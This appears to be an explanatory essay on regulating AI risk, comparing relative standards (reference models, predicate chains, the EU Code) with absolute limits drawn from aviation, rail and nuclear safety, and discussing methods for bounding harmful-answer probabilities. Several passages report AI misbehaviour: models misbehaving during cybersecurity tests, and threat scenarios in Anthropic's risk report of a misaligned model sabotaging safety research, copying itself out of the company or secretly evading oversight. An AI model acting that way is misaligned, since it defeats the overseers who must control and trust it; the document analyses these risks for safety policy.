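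Heart stents and valves are a more worrying case. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* found that trials often allowed a new device to have more than 1.5 times as many bad outcomes as the existing one. If three generations in a row each used the full 1.5-fold allowance, bad outcomes would be 3.4 times as common. The review raises this as a concern but doesn't report that it has happened. It also describes a dissolvable stent that passed trials on early complications. Its designers expected it to cause fewer late complications, but in some studies it did worse than conventional stents. A comparison made soon after an AI model's release could miss later harm in the same way.

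### Devices that resemble other devices

Chains of comparisons are easier to document for medical devices. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) describes "predicate creep", in which each device differs slightly from its predicate in its materials, power source or the part of the body it treats. After many steps, a device can be very different from the first one in the chain. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* (Pai, 2021) reports that long chains quickly make it difficult to work out why the FDA considered a particular device equivalent to older ones.

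AI devices already belong to such chains. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined all 168 that the FDA authorised in 2024, 159 of them through the 510(k) procedure. Those 159 relied on 141 different main predicates. Of these predicates, 137 had themselves reached the market through 510(k), and about a third weren't AI devices. The typical predicate was 2.2 years old, so a chain at that pace would have four or five links in a decade.

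None of this shows that the devices became less safe. Lefkovich and Rothenberg looked for predicate creep in product codes and regulatory classes, which can show that a device has changed but not whether it has become more dangerous. Almarie and colleagues found that only 49 of the 168 public summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity, the rates at which a test correctly identifies people with and without a condition. For most of these devices, outsiders therefore can't use the summaries to check whether accuracy has fallen along the chain.

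Recall figures don't settle the question either, because detecting a decline would require comparing the latest device in a chain with the first one. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* reports that 510(k) devices accounted for 80 of 113 recalls (71%) in the most serious category between 2005 and 2009, but they also made up more than 90% of the clearances and approvals that the review lists for 2003 to 2007. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* reports that the probability of a recall within nine years was 12.6% for 510(k) devices and 32.0% for devices that had gone through the stricter approval process. The stricter process is mainly for riskier devices, so this difference doesn't show that 510(k) is safer.

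### Would the EU Code stop a chain?

The EU Code prevents or limits several ways of gaming a comparison. A company compares its new model with a safe reference model using short benchmarks instead of a trial with people, so it can't shrink the measured difference by strengthening a control group. The benchmarks must be state of the art and follow the Code's rules on elicitation, which should keep the company from testing its new model too lightly. However, the text doesn't explicitly require equal effort in testing both models, or benchmarks sensitive enough to show a difference between them. The company also chooses the reference model, and can choose a different one for each risk.

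To qualify as a reference, a model released since the Code's publication must have completed the full assessment. Whether this prevents chains of comparisons depends on how one reads the Code. Suppose model A completes the full assessment, model B skips outside testing because it is similar to A, and a company wants to use B as the reference for model C. B's developer might argue that B has completed the process too, since the developer still had to analyse the risk, judge it acceptable and report to the AI Office. But the Code treats the steps skipped under these exemptions as parts of the full assessment, and the company may have to complete them later if A loses its status as a reference. B therefore seems not to qualify as a reference, although the Code doesn't state this directly.

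How much minor increases can add up depends on whether the reference model stays fixed. Suppose a company treats a gain of 1 point on a benchmark as minor. If it has to compare every later model with model A, the tenth can score at most 1 point more than A, but if each model can be the reference for the next, the tenth can score 10 points more. Even then, the company would have to judge each model's risk acceptable under its own tiers, so the chain should stop when a model reaches a tier the company considers unacceptable, although the company defines those tiers itself. The Code also doesn't define "minor" or "material" numerically, so a company could argue for measuring an increase as either a difference or a ratio.

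The exemptions can also make gradual change harder to see. A company doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on a model that counts as similarly safe. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to the AI Office.

The exception for models older than the Code would let a chain of comparisons start from a model that nobody had properly examined. But this group can't grow, and the models in it are falling further behind new ones, so the exception should matter less each year.

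### Keeping the reference still

The simplest remedy is a reference with a fixed date. If no model could be more than 25% riskier than the original, the fifth release in the table would fail because it is 28% riskier. *A victim of its own progress* similarly recommends that margins for drugs depend at least partly on the original placebo trials. AI developers have the advantage that they can store an old model and run it again on new tests, whereas nobody can recreate a control group that has never used a modern chatbot.

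An old model used as a fixed reference may score zero on a test hard enough for new ones, which makes the ratio undefined. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a developer that keeps to the standard could also fall behind its rivals. Developers can also change their own rules. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, compares two passages from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The earlier passage required a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK, while the later one refers more generally to acceptance criteria with a margin of security. The EU Code requires a record of changes with every update to a framework, which should make it harder to replace a reference unnoticed.

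A cap on cumulative change would limit the total increase while still letting developers compare each model with the last one. They could estimate the total by multiplying the increases from each comparison, but the errors would build up. If each comparison can be off by 10%, a chain of fifteen can be off by about 45%, even if the errors are independent. Comparing the newest model directly with the first keeps the error at 10%, so a cap is most reliable as an additional comparison, with an older reference model and a wider margin.

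*Silent Revision* quotes a trigger of this type from Anthropic's October 2024 policy. A model needed a new comprehensive assessment if its effective scale was at least four times that of the last model to have one. If each upgrade multiplied effective scale by 1.5, the fourth upgrade would trigger the assessment, since 1.5^4 is about 5.1. If Anthropic had compared each model only with its predecessor, upgrades of that size would never have triggered one. The rule determined when to test again but didn't cap the total risk.

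Someone outside the company could also choose the reference model. Ziosi and colleagues note that in US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. An AI regulator could name a reference model for each risk and specify how to test it. This would prevent a company from choosing its most dangerous accepted model as the reference. It wouldn't necessarily prevent long chains of comparisons, since these still develop even though the FDA reviews every predicate. The regulator would also need access to each reference model and would have to decide how long it remains a valid reference.

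Developers could instead report results against several references, such as both the 2 points and the 20 points in the dangerous-task example. They would then gain little by choosing a flattering comparison, because readers would see the others. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state which type of baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

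The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safeguards as strict as the current industry standard and share enough information for others to do the same. This would help stop one company from having weaker safeguards than the rest. But the industry standard is a reference that can change, so the commitment wouldn't prevent all the companies from accepting more risk together.

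## What would an absolute standard require?

An absolute standard requires a regulator or developer to first decide how much total risk is acceptable and set that as the limit. With a reference model, someone still has to decide whether the model's level of risk is acceptable, even if the model never changes.

### Where other industries got their limits

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours is equivalent, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, to one in 114,155 years of continuous flight. Regulators arrived at this figure from the record of earlier aircraft. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about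 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share of the total:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The minimum endogenous mortality rule, which comes from German railway engineering, starts with the lowest death rate of any age group. In developed countries this is about 2 in 10,000 a year, among children aged 5 to 15. A new transport system may add at most a twentieth of that, or one death per 100,000 people a year, on the assumption that about 20 technical systems put each person at risk.

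In its 1986 safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explicitly compared reactor risk with other risks. For people who live near a reactor, the risk of immediate death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. Other accidents then killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the goal was about 5 in 10 million a year.

Between the UK's two nuclear limits of one in 10,000 and one in a million, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, a test that dates from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. The UK's Health and Safety Executive set the upper limit for the public at a tenth of the limit for workers, and noted that the public limit was about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The ALARP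 test itself compares costs with benefits, not one product with another.

All these limits therefore have a comparison somewhere in their history, but they still don't depend on what competitors do.

Limits on the risk to each person work poorly for catastrophes. If an AI model had a one in 100,000 chance each year of killing everyone, each person's risk would only just reach the railway limit, but the expected number of deaths would be about 80,000 a year. Dutch guidelines for industrial sites deal with this by requiring a probability 100 times lower for an accident that kills ten times as many people. The limit is one in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people and one in 10 million a year for one that kills 100.

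### Building an estimate from its parts

AI doesn't yet have an accident record like aviation's, so researchers have to estimate its total risk piece by piece. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which the research organisation SaferAI published in December 2025, describes a six-step method. Its developers have tested the method mainly on cyberattacks.

1. Choose scenarios. Combining standard lists of attackers, targets and types of attack gives 560 possibilities, which the researchers reduce to a representative few.
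2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how much a model could help.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if a given benchmark task were the hardest one the model could reliably solve. They answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty.
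6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges and calculates the damage, which gives a distribution of possible totals.

Some invented numbers show what comes out. The chance of success here is for the whole attack.

| | Without AI | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker in a year | 4 | 6 |
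| Chance of success | 2% | 3.5% |
| Damage per success | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected damage in a year | $40 million | $126 million |

A limit on total risk applies to the $126 million and a limit on marginal risk to the $86 million difference, so the same analysis works for both kinds of standard. Loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline, so only their total risk can be estimated.

To check the third step, the researchers gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one expert, in a field with plenty of incidents to learn from.

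The fifth step takes the most work, since a single scenario can occupy experts part-time for up to a month. The researchers therefore also tried having language models act as experts. The models' estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups, but tended to be more pessimistic about how much AI would help attackers.

The method is likely to underestimate the worst outcomes. Its ranges describe how unsure the experts are about the average attack, not how much attacks vary, so a rare but enormously damaging attack hardly affects the result. The researchers recommend modelling such cases separately. The method also leaves out the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success. Suppose there is an even chance of 100 attempts that succeed 1% of the time or 300 attempts that succeed 3% of the time. These would produce 1 and 9 successes, an average of 5, but multiplying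 the average number of attempts by the average success rate (200 × 2%) gives only 4.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach using Bayesian networks, which connect the factors in a risk so that new evidence about one updates the estimates of the others. The paper applies this approach to phishing, where attackers trick people into revealing passwords or other information. Such networks can represent the missing link between attackers and success, but only if someone can estimate it.

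### Do developers say how much risk they accept?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Companies did particularly badly on stating a risk tolerance, the most risk they would accept. On this, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%, and the rest below 10%.

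None of the twelve companies specified both a severity and a probability. xAI came fairly close for misuse, with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but like California's law, it gave no probability. Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developers didn't intend), saying its thresholds for them were still exploratory. No company documented how it decided what risk to accept.

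Magic, a smaller developer, comes close to stating an absolute limit in its framework. As Jackson and colleagues report, one part of its cyber threshold concerns a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs, which is a relative test. Another part describes a talented computer science undergraduate who has three months, $1 million of computing power and a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. This second part requires no reference, but "substantial" would have to be replaced with a number to make it an absolute limit.

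The scores measure what companies wrote rather than their conduct, and they involve judgement. Some assessors had helped design the scheme they based the criteria on. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and OpenAI is replacing its own. But the absence of any stated probability doesn't depend on how strictly the assessors marked.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the closest any developer now comes to publishing an absolute assessment, because they rate the risk that remains after safeguards. The August 2026 report covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and known and new types of chemical and biological weapons. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that no rating rose above "low".

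The report also covers Model 2, an internal model that the company has no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A test of what a release would add to existing risk would never apply to such a model, although the model could still do damage inside the company.

For misalignment, the rating rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. More uncertainty can raise a risk estimate substantially, even if the most likely value stays the same. Suppose a company puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 100,000 but allows a 1% chance that it has misjudged the model and the true figure is one in 100. The overall risk is then about one in 9,000. If the chance of a misjudgement rises to 10%, the overall risk becomes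 about one in 1,000.

The report supports its rating with an argument rather than a measurement. It describes eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company. It argues that the relevant kinds of misalignment are unlikely to exist, would do little harm, or would probably be discovered in time. Much of this argument depends on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be able to secretly evade the company's oversight.

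If that claim is right, finding no hidden sabotage is good evidence that there is none. Suppose the initial chance of sabotage is 10% and monitoring would reveal it 90% of the time. After monitoring finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If monitoring would reveal it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9%.

Verbal risk ratings carry little information, since a reader can't tell whether "low" means one in 100 or one in 10,000. In June, the summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 rated the alignment risk "low" while a later section rated it "very low", until Anthropic corrected the summary. Each rating also covers only part of the total risk, and ratings for separate dangers can't be added up without numbers. For example, Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible" without considering harm that people intend.

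A rating can also turn out to rest on a false assumption. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. After discovering the gap, Anthropic raised its earlier rating for known types of weapon.

Outside review helps to show how well an argument supports a risk rating. METR (2026), an independent evaluator with access to some unpublished material, concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. This doesn't mean METR found the risk to be high. In August, Anthropic rated that risk "low", with less confidence because models had reached the top scores on its best tests.

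### Bounds on harmful answers

Researchers can measure one absolute quantity much more directly, namely the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. The simplest method is to ask many times. If n answers include no harmful ones, the upper end of a standard 95% confidence interval for the probability is

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

If all 100 sampled answers to a prompt are harmless, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of a harmful answer still extends up to 3.6%. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million takes about 3.7 million answers to the same prompt, all of them harmless.

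*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find harmful answers that are too rare to appear in a sample. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so its possible answers form a tree. The method searches the branches that look most likely to become harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. It can't search the whole tree and may miss some, so the true probability of a harmful answer is at least this sum.

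The method proved that a small Llama model, asked about the best ways to rob a bank, gives a harmful answer at least 1.34 times in a million. Ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 10%. The true rate could be anywhere between these two figures, which differ by a factor of about 75,000. A regulator could be certain that the model exceeds a limit of one in 10 million, but couldn't tell whether it meets a limit of one in 1,000.

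So this method can prove that a model is too dangerous but not that it is safe enough. Across the experiments, the upper limits ranged from about 4% to 28%. They were high largely because each method could generate only 1,000 tokens, enough for about 11 to 95 full answers. More computation would lower them only slowly.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability instead of proving a bound. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect answers from this unsafe version, and weight each one by

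probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version

Suppose 50 out of 500 answers sampled from an unsafe model are harmful, and each is 100,000 times less likely under the real model. The estimated probability that the real model gives a harmful answer is then 50/500 × 1/100,000, or one in a million. The guarantees against copying limit the same ratio between the two models' probabilities, but they use a safe model as the reference. Using an unsafe model as the reference here gives an estimate of an absolute probability, which doesn't depend on which unsafe model the researchers chose, apart from sampling error.

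With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also tested five models on 313 harmful questions, asking each model every question 10,000 times. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most predictable answer to each question, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. Over 10,000 attempts per question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer.

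Small changes of wording matter as much as repetition. For one question about spreading xenophobia, rephrasing raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A limit that a model meets for one prompt therefore says almost nothing about the next. Angell and colleagues respond by forecasting the worst case over many prompts. If a share s of prompts has a probability above some limit, the chance of meeting at least one such prompt among n is

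1 − (1 − s)^n

If s is 1%, that is 63% for 100 prompts. The forecasts worked well on held-out rephrased questions, but those came from the same set as the questions used to make the forecasts. Real users and attackers may ask very different questions.

A harmful answer also doesn't always lead to harm. If one answer in a million is harmful, a model that answers a million questions a day gives one harmful answer a day on average, or 365 a year. If one in 10,000 of those led to a serious injury, there would be one injury about every 27 years. Nobody knows the actual fraction, and it varies enormously between prompts. In most of their experiments, Nazeri and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. One of the harmful answers about bank robbery began with a warning and general information.

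Bounds on single answers can also understate harm, because an attacker can combine answers that are harmless individually, as in the experiment that paired Claude with weaker models. These bounds also don't cover what an agent does over a long task.

### Objections to absolute limits

Critics can fairly object that nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Aviation engineers don't observe one-in-a-billion failures either, but they can calculate the probability from the known failure rates of parts and the use of independent backups. That method doesn't carry over to AI models, which have no comparable parts.

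A developer can, however, set absolute limits on things it can test. Stelling and colleagues suggest requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to get past safeguards succeed, and they found no company with a measurable limit of this kind. About 370 failed attempts in a row would support the claim that a system meets this limit at the usual level of confidence, though only for the type of attack tested. Some design rules need no probability. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a requirement that no single failure may cause a death.

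Another objection is that society hasn't agreed on how much AI risk to accept. Governments at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit set out to define when risks become severe, but Jackson and colleagues report that no authoritative set of thresholds exists. Relative standards don't avoid this problem, since someone still has to choose an acceptable reference and margin. Stelling and colleagues also point out that a company that states no risk tolerance still has one, implied by its choice of safeguards.

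A strict cap can also block a model that does far more good than harm. If a medical model caused 10 deaths a year and prevented 1,000, blocking it under a limit of 5 would result in 990 more deaths a year. ALARP takes costs and benefits into account below the upper limit, and Anthropic's February 2026 report includes a section on benefits. The case for a cap that benefits can't override is much stronger for catastrophes, because the people who would die may not be the ones who gain, and developers have an incentive to exaggerate the gains.

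The hardest objection is that if a limit applies to the combined risk from all AI, and other companies' models have already reached it, nobody can release a new model, even one that would replace a more dangerous one. A regulator could instead give each developer a share, as aviation divides its total among 100 possible failures. With a total limit of 1% a year and ten developers, each would get 0.1%. But an eleventh developer would either push the total over the limit or reduce everyone else's share, and the regulator would still have to assign the risk of attacks that use several companies' models.

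### Combining a cap with a comparison

A rule can use an absolute cap to limit the total and a relative test to catch large increases below it. One version, modelled on the two UK nuclear limits, would have three parts:

- Above the cap L, the developer may not release the model, whatever competitors have done.
- Below a lower level B, the developer may release it without a comparison.
- In between, the model's risk may exceed that of an approved reference model by at most m, and the developer must adopt every safeguard that is reasonably practicable.

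Suppose a regulator applies this to novices' success rate at a dangerous task, with L = 20%, B = 5% and m = 3 points. Novices succeed 12% of the time with the approved reference model and 28% of the time with a rival's model that is already on the market.

| New model's success rate | Cap of 20% | Increase over the reference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Passes | No comparison needed | Release |
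| 14% | Passes | 2 points | Release with practicable safeguards |
| 18% | Passes | 6 points | Block |
| 22% | Fails | 10 points | Block |

The cap alone would have allowed the model at 18%, despite the sudden increase. On its own, a comparison with the rival would have allowed all four. If the regulator approves each new model as the next reference, the rate can rise from 12% to 15% and then 18%, but another full step to 21% would exceed the cap. A cap on cumulative change would also stop the rise, but at a level that depends on the starting rate. Setting m at zero would turn the middle part into GAMAB, the rule that a new system must be at least as good as the old one.

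Both tests have to allow for measurement error. If 14 of 100 novices succeed, the 95% interval extends to about 22%, so the trial can't rule out a rate above the cap. If 28 of 200 succeed, the interval ends just below 20%. Detecting a difference of 3 points from the reference takes far more people.

The rule is hardest to defend when a model exceeds the cap but is safer than one already available. At 22%, the new model is 6 points below the rival's, and blocking it may do little good if attackers use the rival's model instead. Blocking it could even do harm if the new model would have drawn attackers away from the rival's. The regulator could allow an exception when a developer shows that its model would replace a more dangerous one. But the developer would have to prove what users would do without its model, and if the exception were easy to get, the cap would soon become another comparison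 with the most dangerous model on the market.
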